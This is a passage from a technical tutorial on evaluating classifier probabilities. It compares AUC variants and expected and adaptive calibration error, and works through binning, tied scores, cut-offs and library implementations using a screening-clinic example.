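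Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. By default the weights follow the curve 6t(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold, so they are highest when the two errors are equally bad. This would suit the screening clinic poorly, because a threshold of 0.5 gets about ten times the weight of 0.025. Hand advises researchers who know more about the costs to use their own weights as well as the default. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand, 2012) proposes a different default with heavily unbalanced data in mind.

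Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming that users always pick the best cut-off. Users may not know how to find it, and the best cut-off in one sample may not be the best in the next. They instead pick a case at random, use its score as the cut-off, and treat all cost proportions as equally likely. The expected loss is then

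2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2.

The second term depends only on how common the outcome is, and the assumption about costs is now the same for every model. A higher AUC therefore always means a lower expected loss. Flach and colleagues also show that the H measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and argue that its default weights are at least as arbitrary as equal weights.

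The reply shows that AUC can be a coherent average of losses, but few people would want that average. In the screening example, the loss is 0.455 for the original model and would still be 0.428 for a perfect ranking, because a threshold chosen at random is usually bad. Someone who derives the threshold from costs is much closer to the user Hand has in mind. Neither side disputes that AUC is a sound measure of ranking, and it is safest to use it only for that.

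### Confidence-weighted AUC

Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a version of AUC that takes the size of the probabilities into account. Ordinary AUC gives every pair of a positive and a negative case the same weight. Confidence-weighted AUC (cwAUC) multiplies the model's confidence in its predicted class for one case by its confidence for the other, and uses the product as the pair's weight. Write w for this weight, and let z be 1, ½ or 0 depending on whether the pair is ranked correctly, tied or ranked wrongly. Then

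cwAUC − AUC = Cov(w, z) / E[w].

The difference is positive if the model tends to be more confident about the pairs it ranks correctly. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret the difference as the value that calibration adds to the ranking.

Their tests give this reading mixed support. On simulated data with perfect calibration, cwAUC was higher than AUC for nine of ten score distributions, in one case by 0.21. When the outcomes were unrelated to the scores, cwAUC was lower for all ten. On fifteen real datasets, using a tree-based model without recalibration, the differences were small. The largest gain was 0.021, and cwAUC was lower than AUC on three datasets. Martin-Maroto and colleagues suggest that this is because the AUCs were already high and the probabilities carried little information beyond the ranking.

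They also acknowledge that cwAUC does not measure the risk of overconfidence. On a dataset for predicting income, isotonic regression raised cwAUC from 0.943 to 0.947, but by their own test, the risk of overconfidence rose from 0% to 100%.

The screening example shows another problem. At a cut-off of 0.5, the predicted class is "no disease" for group A (confidence 0.99) and group B (0.95), and "disease" for group C (only 0.55).

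| Scores for A, B and C | AUC | cwAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.01, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.814 | 0.753 |
| Squared: 0.0001, 0.0025, 0.3025 | 0.814 | 0.777 |
| Isotonic regression: 0.026, 0.026, 0.55 | 0.828 | 0.773 |
| Observed rates: 0.03, 0.02, 0.55 | 0.842 | 0.794 |

Even when each group's predicted probability equals its observed rate, cwAUC is lower than AUC, because the model is correctly most confident about low-risk patients but ranks the sick patients among them badly. Squaring the probabilities makes them poorly calibrated but raises cwAUC from 0.753 to 0.777. cwAUC therefore responds to changes that don't affect AUC, but sometimes in the wrong direction, so it can't replace measuring calibration directly.

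## Computing adaptive calibration error step by step

For a binary outcome, ECE and ACE differ only in where their bins begin and end. Computing either requires only the predicted probability p and the outcome y (1 or 0) of each case.

### Equal-width bins: ECE

To compute ECE for N cases with B bins:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B intervals of equal length. With ten bins, the edges are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
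2. Put each case into the interval that contains its predicted probability, and count the cases n_b in each bin b.
3. In every bin that isn't empty, compute the average prediction p̄_b and the observed frequency ȳ_b.
4. Multiply each gap by the bin's share of the cases and add up the results:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|.

The weights matter because equal-width bins can hold very different numbers of cases. Without the weights, a bin with three patients would count as much as a bin with three thousand.

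### Equal-mass bins: ACE

To compute ACE for a binary outcome with R bins:

1. Sort the cases by predicted probability, from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into R groups of N/R cases. With 1,000 cases and ten bins, the first 100 cases form the first bin, the next 100 form the second, and so on.
3. Compute the average prediction p̄_r and the observed frequency ȳ_r in each bin r.
4. Average the R gaps:

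ACE = (1/R) × Σ_r |ȳ_r − p̄_r|.

The formula has no weights because every bin holds the same share of the cases, 1/R. If N is not a multiple of R, some bins hold one more case than others, and weighting each bin by its size, as in ECE, keeps the average correct.

With more than two classes, the evaluator repeats the procedure for each class and averages the results. In the formula that Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) give in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*,

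ACE = (1/KR) × Σ_k Σ_r |ȳ_rk − p̄_rk|,

K is the number of classes. For each class k, the evaluator sorts all N cases by their predicted probability for that class, and ȳ_rk is the share of cases in bin r that belong to class k. With three possible diseases and ten bins, ACE is the average of thirty gaps.

A binary outcome also has two classes, "event" and "no event", but averaging over them changes nothing. The probability of no event is 1 − p, and its outcome is 1 − y. Sorting by 1 − p reverses the list, so the cuts produce the same groups in the opposite order. In each group the gap is

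|(1 − ȳ_r) − (1 − p̄_r)| = |ȳ_r − p̄_r|.

Both classes have the same ACE, so their average is that same number and one column of probabilities is enough. (This assumes bins of exactly equal size, and tied cases that also reverse their order.)

ECE and binary ACE can both be written more simply in terms of event counts. The average prediction in a bin, multiplied by the number of cases in the bin, is the number of events the model predicts there. The evaluator can therefore compute either measure by taking the absolute difference between predicted and observed events in each bin, adding up the differences and dividing by N.

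### Where the two measures come from

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, along with maximum calibration error, which measures only the largest gap. Later papers usually cite their follow-up, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). Neither paper specifies how to form the bins. In the first, the predictions are "sorted and partitioned into ten bins", and the second uses almost the same words. Sorting suggests bins with equal numbers of cases, since fixed intervals don't require it. The recalibration method in the 2015 paper also uses bins of that kind. But in both papers each test prediction "falls into one of the bins", which fits fixed intervals just as well.

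Nixon and colleagues point out this ambiguity. Because of it, the original ECE may have been closer to what we now call ACE. Guo and colleagues used equally spaced bins in 2017, and most later work on neural networks followed them.

Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, proposed bins that adapt to the data. They studied models such as part-of-speech taggers, whose probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1. A tagger with 47 possible tags has to give nearly all of them a tiny probability for any one word. Evenly spaced bins then hold many predictions at the ends of the scale but few in the middle, where the observed frequencies become erratic. If every bin instead holds β predictions, the standard error of its observed frequency is at most 0.5/√β, wherever the bin lies.

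Nguyen and O'Connor's procedure fixes the size of the bins instead of their number. The evaluator chooses a target size β, cuts the sorted list after every β cases, and merges the last bin into the previous one if the last is too small. With β = 300, the 1,000 screening patients would form bins of 300, 300 and 400. The procedure also squares the gaps, averages them with weights for bin size, and takes the square root. In one test, Nguyen and O'Connor used 100,000 tweets, in bins of 5,000, to compare two models that predicted whether a tweet had contained a smiley. Naive Bayes had a calibration error of 0.105 and logistic regression 0.041, although naive Bayes had a slightly higher F1 score.

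Nixon and colleagues introduced the name "adaptive calibration error" at a computer vision workshop in June 2019 and revised the paper in August 2020. Their version uses absolute gaps, fixes the number of bins and averages over classes. They recommended adaptive bins because, in their experiments on image classifiers, using them made the ranking of recalibration methods depend less on the number of bins.

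Papers still use the names ECE and ACE inconsistently. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* (2025) reports both and computes them with the same weighted formula. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) calls its measure ECE but computes it with 15 equal-mass bins, because equal-width bins leave the high-confidence range empty when the outcome is rare. Readers therefore have to check the binning rule before comparing two published values.

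### The screening example with ten bins

With ten equal-width bins, groups A (predicted 0.01) and B (predicted 0.05) both fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1. Group C (predicted 0.55) falls in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, and the other eight bins are empty.

| Equal-width bin | Patients | Events predicted | Events observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 (A and B) | 900 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 (C) | 100 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

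The differences add up to 2, so ECE is 2/1,000 = 0.002. This low value is no more informative than comparing the totals for the whole sample, which also differ by 2.

Ten equal-mass bins hold 100 patients each. Group A fills the first five, group B the next four, and group C the last. We assume events are spread evenly within each group, so each of A's bins has three events and each of B's has two.

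| Equal-mass bins | Group | Events predicted per bin | Events observed per bin | Difference per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 to 9 | B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | C | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The differences add up to 5 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 22, so ACE is 22/1,000 = 0.022, eleven times the ECE. If the observed rates are the true ones, ACE also equals the true calibration error, because half the patients have a gap of 0.02 and 40% have a gap of 0.03, which averages to 0.022 over all patients.

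ACE detects the error here because none of its bins contains patients from two groups. Equal-width bins would do the same if they were narrow enough. With 25 bins, each 0.04 wide, A and B would be in separate bins and ECE would also be 0.022.

### How errors cancel inside a bin

Both measures sum the signed errors within a bin before taking the absolute value, so the errors for A and B nearly cancelled in the first equal-width bin. Because |a + b| is never larger than |a| + |b|, merging two bins can lower the estimate but cannot raise it, and splitting a bin cannot lower it.

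Nixon and colleagues constructed an extreme case to show how badly this can go wrong. A classifier makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 450 of them a confidence of 0.52, and all of these are wrong. It gives the other 550 a confidence of 0.58, and all of these are right. With ten equal-width bins, every prediction falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The average confidence there is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is only 0.003. Yet the predictions at 0.52 are off by 0.52 and those at 0.58 are off by 0.42. The average gap is

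0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

Two equal-mass bins come much closer to this value. The first contains all 450 wrong predictions and 50 of the right ones, with an average confidence of 0.526 and an accuracy of 0.1, so its gap is 0.426. The second contains 500 right predictions with a gap of 0.42. ACE is the average of the two gaps, 0.423.

ACE is still too low, because the 50 right predictions in the first bin offset some of the error from the wrong ones. Ten equal-mass bins don't help, since the fifth bin contains 50 predictions of each kind and ACE is again 0.423. With twenty bins of 50, a bin boundary happens to fall between the two values, and ACE is 0.465.

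Equal-mass bins can also hide errors that equal-width bins reveal. Where predictions are sparse, as they often are for the people at highest risk in a screening programme, an equal-mass bin must cover a wide range of scores to collect enough cases. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring patients out of 1,000 are 50 with a predicted probability of 0.25 and 50 with 0.75, and half of each group have the disease. Ten equal-width bins separate the two groups, each with a gap of 0.25, which adds 0.025 to ECE. Ten equal-mass bins put all 100 patients in the last bin, where the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so these patients add nothing to ACE. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive bins can become too wide where there are few predictions.

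Pooling datasets can also let errors cancel, because a model may overestimate risk at one medical centre and underestimate it at another. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* tested its model on images from one centre at a time, and the share of cancers differed between centres. It therefore computed the calibration error separately for each set of held-out images and then averaged the results.

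### Tied scores

Splitting a sorted list into equal groups is simple if all the scores are different. In the screening example, however, 500 patients share the score 0.01, and how the software orders them determines which of five bins each patient goes in. We assumed that events were spread evenly across these bins, but if the software sorts tied patients by outcome, all 15 events in group A end up in one bin and all 8 in group B end up in another.

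| Bins | Events predicted per bin | Events observed per bin | Difference per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bins from A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One bin from A | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Three bins from B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| One bin from B | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| One bin from C | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The differences now add up to 4 + 14 + 15 + 3 = 36, so ACE rises from 0.022 to 0.036, even though the predictions and outcomes are the same. This can easily happen by accident. For example, Python sorts a list of (score, outcome) pairs by outcome when the scores are equal. A data file that lists all the sick patients first can have the same effect.

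An evaluator can avoid the problem by shuffling the cases before sorting, which gives about 0.022 on average in this example, though the result varies slightly between shuffles. Another option is to replace each outcome with the average outcome among all cases with the same score, which gives exactly 0.022 because the order of tied cases no longer matters. A third is to keep tied cases in the same bin. The screening patients then form three bins of 500, 400 and 100, so the average must again be weighted by bin size. The weighted average is 0.022, while the unweighted average would be 0.017.

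Ties are common. Isotonic regression and histogram binning both give many cases the same probability, and so do language models when prompted for their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six language models to answer questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most frequent numbers accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers.

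With ten equal-mass bins, a single number can therefore fill several bins. When GPT-5.2 said 95, it was right 85% of the time, a gap of 0.10. If the software put the wrong answers first, the average gap for these answers could rise to as much as

0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.185.

The order of Gemini's many answers at exactly 100% confidence doesn't matter. Gemini was right on 79% of them, and no bin of these answers can be underconfident, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

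Round confidence values also cause problems for equal-width bins because they often fall exactly on a bin edge. LLaMA-4-Maverick gave 35.6% of its answers a confidence of 90. With ten bins, those answers go with either the 80s or the higher 90s, depending on a convention that few papers report.

### How two libraries cut the bins

Two open-source Python libraries show how much the details can vary. TorchUncertainty has tools for measuring the uncertainty of neural networks, and PyHealth has tools for medical prediction models. Both cite Nixon and colleagues.

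| | TorchUncertainty | PyHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability used for a binary outcome | That of the predicted class | That of one fixed class |
| Default bins | 10, equal-mass | 20, equal-width; equal-mass on request |
| Leftover cases | One extra in each of the first bins | One extra in each of the last bins |
| Tied scores in equal-mass bins | Can be split between bins | Can be split between bins |
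| Average over classes | No | In a separate function |

TorchUncertainty's code for adaptive calibration error first converts a binary probability p to the larger of p and 1 − p, and the outcome to "right" or "wrong". This makes no difference in the screening example, because the converted scores (0.99, 0.95 and 0.55) still separate the groups and the gaps stay the same size. In other data, the conversion can hide errors. Suppose the event happens in 20% of the cases predicted at 0.1 and in all of those predicted at 0.9. The model underestimates both by 0.1. After conversion, both sets have a confidence of 0.9, with accuracies of 80% and 100%. If the sets are the same size and mixed evenly across the bins, the measured error is zero.

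PyHealth keeps the two sets separate because its binary function uses the probability of a single class. But the user has to request equal-mass bins, since the default is 20 equal-width bins, each 0.05 wide. The function puts a score on an edge into the lower bin. In the screening example, group B's score of 0.05 is on an edge, so B joins A in the first bin and the result is 0.002. If the user supplies the probabilities of not having the disease, the scores become 0.99 for A and 0.95 for B. B's score is still on an edge, but the lower bin no longer contains A, so the result is 0.022.

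Both libraries sort the scores and cut the list by position. Neither specifies a sort that preserves the original order of tied cases, so shuffling the data beforehand doesn't guarantee a random order within ties. Averaging the outcomes of tied cases first is safer.

R users can also confuse adaptive calibration error with another metric that has the same abbreviation. Marinho (2026), in *Package {probcal}*, documents a function named ace() that computes "average calibration error". It uses equal-width bins and gives every non-empty bin the same weight. With ten bins, it would return about 0.001 for the screening example, a twentieth of the adaptive calibration error. The package also offers equal-frequency bins for recalibration. These keep ties together because the package cuts at values of the score instead of positions in the list. If a user asked for ten such bins on the screening data,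 only three would contain patients, one for each group.

### How much the choice of bins changes the result

The screening example and Nixon and colleagues' constructed case both exaggerate the usual difference between ECE and ACE. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compared the two kinds of bins on a larger scale, in an audit of how well models predict disease across patient groups. The audit covered 78 groups, defined by characteristics such as income, insurance and race, for each of 16 diseases, a total of 1,248 combinations. The patients were synthetic, so the results show how the measures behave on plausible clinical data, not how any real model performs.

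With ten bins, the average error was 0.076 for equal-mass bins and 0.069 for equal-width bins. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96, so both methods identified largely the same groups as the worst calibrated. The two values for a group differed by 0.010 on average, but the largest difference was 0.069, as large as the average equal-width error. The choice of bins would therefore rarely change the overall findings of this audit, but it could change the conclusion about a particular group.

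Small samples may explain why the equal-mass values were higher. Half the groups had 308 test patients or fewer, so each of their equal-mass bins held at most about 31. Equal-width binning often leaves some bins empty, so the patients fall into fewer, larger bins, where chance has less effect.

Dai and Wang found larger differences, in the opposite direction, on real answers from language models. The table shows their results with ten bins on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

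| Model | Confidence scale | Equal-width | Equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0 to 100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0 to 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The third decimal is not very reliable, because elsewhere the paper gives equal-width errors of 0.07 and 0.10 for the same two models on the same questions and the 0-to-100 scale. Dai and Wang say the differences arise because the answers cluster on a few numbers, and note that the differences shrink on the 0-to-20 scale, where the answers are more evenly spread.

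The equal-mass value can be lower than the equal-width value only if at least one equal-mass bin combines answers that the equal-width bins keep apart. Clustering alone can't lower it, because splitting a bin never reduces the estimate. Such a combination is most likely at the bottom of the list, where the few answers with low stated confidence are spread over most of the scale but share one or two bins. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel, as they did for the patients at 0.25 and 0.75.

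Differences of this size can reverse a comparison between models. On the 0-to-100 scale, GPT-5.2 is better calibrated than LLaMA-4-Maverick with either kind of bin. But if one paper reported the equal-width value for GPT-5.2 (0.082) and another reported the equal-mass value for LLaMA-4-Maverick (0.078), a reader would conclude that LLaMA-4-Maverick is better calibrated.

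## Choosing which predictions count and how gaps are combined

The screening model predicts a single outcome, so each patient contributes one probability to ACE. A model that chooses among ten diseases gives ten probabilities per patient, and the evaluator must decide which of them to check and how to combine the results. Nixon and colleagues treat these choices as settings of one measure, general calibration error. Besides the number of bins, it has five settings with two options each, which makes 32 versions: equal-width or equal-mass bins, the top class or all classes, pooled or separate classes, a cut-off for tiny probabilities or no cut-off, and absolute or squared gaps.

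Besides using different bins, ECE and ACE count different predictions. ECE uses only the probability of the class the model ranks highest and pools the classes, while ACE uses the probabilities of all classes and keeps the classes separate. The bins may therefore explain little of the difference between a multiclass model's ECE and ACE.

### The top class or all classes

Measuring calibration for the top class alone shows how far to trust the model's answer. That is enough if software simply acts on the predicted class. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that it is also the only option when a classifier reports no other probabilities.

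A top-class measure ignores the probability of 0.3 that a model gives its second-ranked disease, even though a doctor may need to rule that disease out. The omission matters more when the right answer is uncertain. Nixon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on handwritten digits after randomly reassigning up to 5% of the labels. As they reassigned more labels, ECE left out a larger number of sizeable predictions.

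To cover every class with equal-width bins, they define static calibration error (SCE):

SCE = (1/K) × Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) × |ȳ_bk − p̄_bk|,

where n_bk is the number of predictions for class k in bin b. ACE is the same average with equal-mass bins. The name is not used consistently. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, define static calibration error as the sum over classes instead of the average, which makes it K times as large.

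### How near-zero probabilities swamp the average

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 images into ten equally common classes and picks each class for 100 images. It always gives its top class a probability of 0.955 and each of the other nine 0.005. The top class is correct for 64% of images, and the errors are spread evenly, so each of the other nine is correct for 4%.

For any one class, the model has made 100 predictions of 0.955, with a gap of 0.315, and 900 predictions of 0.005, with a gap of 0.035. Ten equal-mass bins separate the two kinds exactly, and ACE is

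(0.315 + 9 × 0.035)/10 = 0.063.

This is a fifth of the error in the top class. The model is badly overconfident when it assigns a high probability, but nine out of ten bins contain only predictions close to zero, where gaps are small.

With more classes, ACE shrinks further. An image's predicted probabilities add up to 1, and so do its outcomes (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), so the absolute differences between them can't total more than 2. ACE and SCE average over the K classes, so neither can exceed 2/K, however bad the model is. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the limit is 0.002. ACE values can therefore be compared only between models with the same number of classes.

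### Dropping tiny probabilities

Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) is ACE computed only on predictions above a cut-off. Nixon and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 0.01 or 0.001. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of medical signals, describes ACE as TACE with a cut-off of zero. Lane reports that the inventors recommend ACE in general but TACE when there are more than 100 classes.

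In the ten-class example, a cut-off of 0.01 removes the nine small probabilities for each image, and TACE is 0.315. But TACE has its own defect, which appears when we recalibrate the model. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers 0.955 to 0.606 and raises 0.005 to 0.044, which is above the cut-off, so the small probabilities are no longer removed.

| Measure | Original model | After temperature scaling |
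|---|---|---|
| Top class only | 0.315 | 0.034 |
| ACE | 0.063 | 0.007 |
| TACE, cut-off 0.01 | 0.315 | 0.007 |

The top-class error and ACE both fall by a factor of nine, but TACE falls by a factor of 46. The small probabilities now exceed the cut-off, so TACE includes them again, which lowers the average. To compare recalibration methods fairly, an evaluator could select the predictions once, using the original model, and keep the same ones for every method.

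A cut-off is also risky when the outcome is rare. In the screening example, TACE with a cut-off of 0.01 would drop all 500 patients in group A, because their score is not above 0.01. The error among the other 500 patients is 12/500 = 0.024, close to the ACE of 0.022, so the clinic could not tell from TACE that anything was wrong. Yet the dropped patients, whom the clinic wrongly leaves untreated, account for 15 of the 78 events. Nixon and colleagues themselves note that for a rare disease, the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 may be the one that matters.

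Evidence suggests that ACE works less well in practice when there are many classes. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ranked 6,466 image-network designs by seven calibration measures. Most of the measures gave similar rankings. But on a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes, multiclass ACE (the class-wise error with equal-mass bins) correlated negatively with the widely used measures. The problem was milder on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

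Tao and colleagues suspect that the bins give too much weight to low-ranked predictions, and conclude that the measure may be unreliable. With ten bins and 120 equally common classes, even the highest bin for a class holds twelve times as many images as the class does, so it mixes confident predictions with tiny ones. But the measure's disagreement with others doesn't by itself show which is wrong, since several of the others use only the top class's probability.

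### Classes pooled or separate

Pooling the classes checks the model's confidence on average, so it can miss errors that checking each class separately would catch. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, the errors for two diseases cancel, so the model passes the pooled check but fails the separate ones.

Nixon and colleagues tested how much this matters using two forms of histogram binning. The ordinary form fits one correction to all classes pooled together, and the other fits a separate correction for each class. They measured the top-class error for both forms using equal-width bins.

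| Recalibration | CIFAR-10, pooled | CIFAR-10, separate | ImageNet, pooled | ImageNet, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Histogram binning, pooled | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| Histogram binning by class | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.156 |

On ImageNet, two recalibration methods each do best on the measure that groups the data as they do. Ordinary histogram binning removes 78% of the calibration error when the classes are pooled but only 19% when they are separated. Binning by class has the lowest error when the classes are separated, but on the pooled measure it is worse than no recalibration.

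Some of the large ImageNet values are probably noise. The standard validation set has only 50 images per class, which leaves very few for each bin.

Averaging over separate classes also gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. Lane lists variants that weight classes by their size or by their importance. If one disease matters far more than the others, the simplest solution is to report its calibration error separately.

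### Absolute or squared gaps

The squared version takes the square root of the average squared gap, as Nguyen and O'Connor did, so large gaps count for more. In the screening example it is

√(0.5 × 0.02² + 0.4 × 0.03²) = 0.024,

compared with 0.022 for absolute gaps. (Nixon and colleagues' formula omits the averaging. With ten bins it would give 0.075 here, and more bins would raise it further.) Maximum calibration error is 0.03.

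The choice between absolute and squared gaps matters more when errors are concentrated. Suppose one model is off by 0.02 for every patient, while another is off by 0.2 for a tenth of patients and exactly right for the rest. Averaging the absolute gaps gives both models an error of 0.02. Averaging the squared gaps and taking the square root gives the second model an error of 0.063, about three times the first model's.

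Squared gaps can also be better for detecting miscalibration. Lane cites experiments on synthetic data in which tests based on squared gaps missed fewer miscalibrated models. Absolute gaps are easier to interpret. An error of 0.02 means that predictions are off by two percentage points on average.

### Eight recalibration methods ranked 32 ways

Nixon and colleagues applied eight recalibration methods to one image classifier, a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and ranked the results with each of the 32 versions. The methods included vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling, which lets every logit affect every other. Here are the rankings by five versions, with 1 for the lowest error.

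| Method | ECE | ECE with equal-mass bins | SCE | ACE | TACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Temperature scaling fitted to ECE | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Histogram binning, bootstrap version | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Histogram binning by class | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Matrix scaling | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
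| Neural network scaling | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Across the 32 versions, six of the eight methods rank first at least once. Temperature scaling ranks first by ECE but drops to fifth if only the bins change. The bins matter much less for measures that cover all classes separately. SCE and ACE differ only in their bins, and their rankings are identical except that the two kinds of temperature scaling swap places. The cut-off has a bigger effect for these measures, moving isotonic regression from last by ACE to third by TACE.

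The paper gives only ranks, not the errors behind them, so some of the reversals may reflect tiny differences. The 32 versions also overlap because, with ten classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.01 can't exclude it.

### Which settings give stable rankings

Since the settings change the ranking, Nixon and colleagues looked for versions that give consistent results. In one experiment, they ranked the recalibration methods with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and calculated the rank correlation between the results, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In another, they used CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They ranked ten models with the same architecture on each dataset and calculated how well different versions of the measure agreed.

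| Setting | Across bin numbers, CIFAR-10 | Between versions, CIFAR-10 | Between versions, Fashion-MNIST | Between versions, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-mass bins | 0.593 | 0.508 | 0.206 | 0.116 |
| Equal-width bins | 0.368 | 0.578 | 0.294 | 0.157 |
| Absolute gaps | 0.535 | 0.431 | 0.203 | 0.348 |
| Squared gaps | 0.425 | 0.605 | 0.272 | 0.194 |

The first column is the main evidence for equal-mass bins. Rankings were also more stable across bin numbers when the metric covered all classes (0.604) rather than just the top class (0.357), and when it kept classes separate (0.555) than when it didn't (0.406). But in the other experiment, versions with equal-mass bins agreed with each other less than versions with equal-width bins did, on all three datasets.

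The two results don't contradict each other. The first matters more to someone who has to pick a number of bins without much guidance. The second is harder to interpret, because versions that measure different things needn't agree. Neither result shows that a ranking is correct, since a measure can produce a stable ranking that is wrong. The first result also comes from a single network on a single dataset, which is weak support for a general recommendation.

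The case for squared gaps is weaker still. Nixon and colleagues recommend them, although absolute gaps were more stable across different numbers of bins. Squared gaps did give better agreement between versions on two of the three datasets. The other argument for them is based on the average ECE after choosing the temperature by minimising each version in turn. On ImageNet, this was 0.027 with squared gaps and 0.054 with absolute ones, but on CIFAR-10 absolute gaps did better, with 0.012 against 0.016.

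The same experiment shows that a method can score better on a measure when it was tuned using a similar one. On CIFAR-10, temperatures chosen with equal-width bins gave an average ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.018 for those chosen with equal-mass bins. On a control measure with equal-mass bins and squared gaps, the two scored almost the same, at 0.0035 and 0.0034.

### What later comparisons found

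Some conclusions hold whichever measure is used. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that comparisons between families of image models came out similarly under ECE and under two scores that need no bins. It also found that the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration could reverse when the bin size changed.

Recent comparisons of recalibration methods avoid relying on binned errors. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a dataset with a model. All but 41 used tabular data rather than images. They judged methods by how much they improved proper scores, mainly the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Smooth corrections beat methods based on binning.

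This is quite different from Nixon and colleagues' ranking, where one of the two forms of histogram binning came first on 17 of the 32 versions. The models, data and test all differ. Histogram binning creates ties, which can lower a binned calibration error while discarding useful differences between cases. The Brier score penalises that loss. Berta and colleagues prefer proper scores for this reason and because ECE depends heavily on its settings.

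Proper scores can disagree, however. Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers and 30 binary tabular tasks. Isotonic regression reduced the Brier score by 3.7% on average but slightly increased log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Isotonic regression can output exactly 0 or 1, and the log-loss penalty for a mistake at those values has no limit.

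The most consistent methods were beta calibration (a more flexible variant of Platt scaling) and Venn–Abers prediction (which combines two isotonic regressions). They cut log-loss by about 14% on average, compared with 10% for Platt scaling. Recalibrating models that were already strong often did not help or made them worse.

For a binary outcome, the choice between ECE and ACE often matters little. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* predicts whether compounds act on three protein targets. ECE and ACE showed such similar patterns that the paper discusses them together and later plots only ACE. But the preprint's results for hERG, a target on which only 8% of compounds are active, are an exception. Platt scaling cut ECE by about half, from 0.029 to 0.015, but ACE by only a fifth, from 0.025 to 0.020, and the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.0541 to 0.0547. Judged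 by ECE alone, the correction would have seemed much more successful than it was.

### Which settings suit which decision

For a decision about one outcome, such as whether to treat a patient, the evaluator should use the probability of that outcome for every case, without a cut-off. With only one outcome, there is nothing to pool, and ACE with absolute gaps is a reasonable default.

If the decision is whether to accept a model's answer or pass the case to a person, the top class matters most. The pooled error shows whether the model's confidence matches the overall share of correct answers. Separate errors for each predicted class show where the pooled error is misleading, if each class has enough cases.

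A doctor weighing several diagnoses needs to know the calibration error for every disease. Reporting these errors separately is better than averaging them, because the average shrinks as diseases are added and can hide a serious error in one of them.

With hundreds of classes, a cut-off makes sense if users see only a shortlist of likely answers. The cut-off should match the shortlist. Every method should be judged on the same predictions. If an unlikely class could be dangerous, the evaluator should check that class separately, without a cut-off.

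Summing squared gaps makes sense when users have many different decision thresholds, because a wider gap between the predicted and true probability is more likely to contain someone's threshold, and the resulting mistake tends to be more serious. For safety-critical uses, Lane suggests that the maximum gap may be appropriate, but warns that it is very sensitive to where the bin boundaries are placed.

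Evaluators should fix the settings before comparing methods. Otherwise, they can too easily find a version of the measure that makes their favourite method win.

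## Choosing the number of bins and allowing for sampling noise

So far we have treated the observed rates in the screening example as the true ones, but observed rates vary by chance. Group B had 8 events among 400 patients. Another 400 patients with the same true risk might have had 5 or 12, which would have changed ACE.

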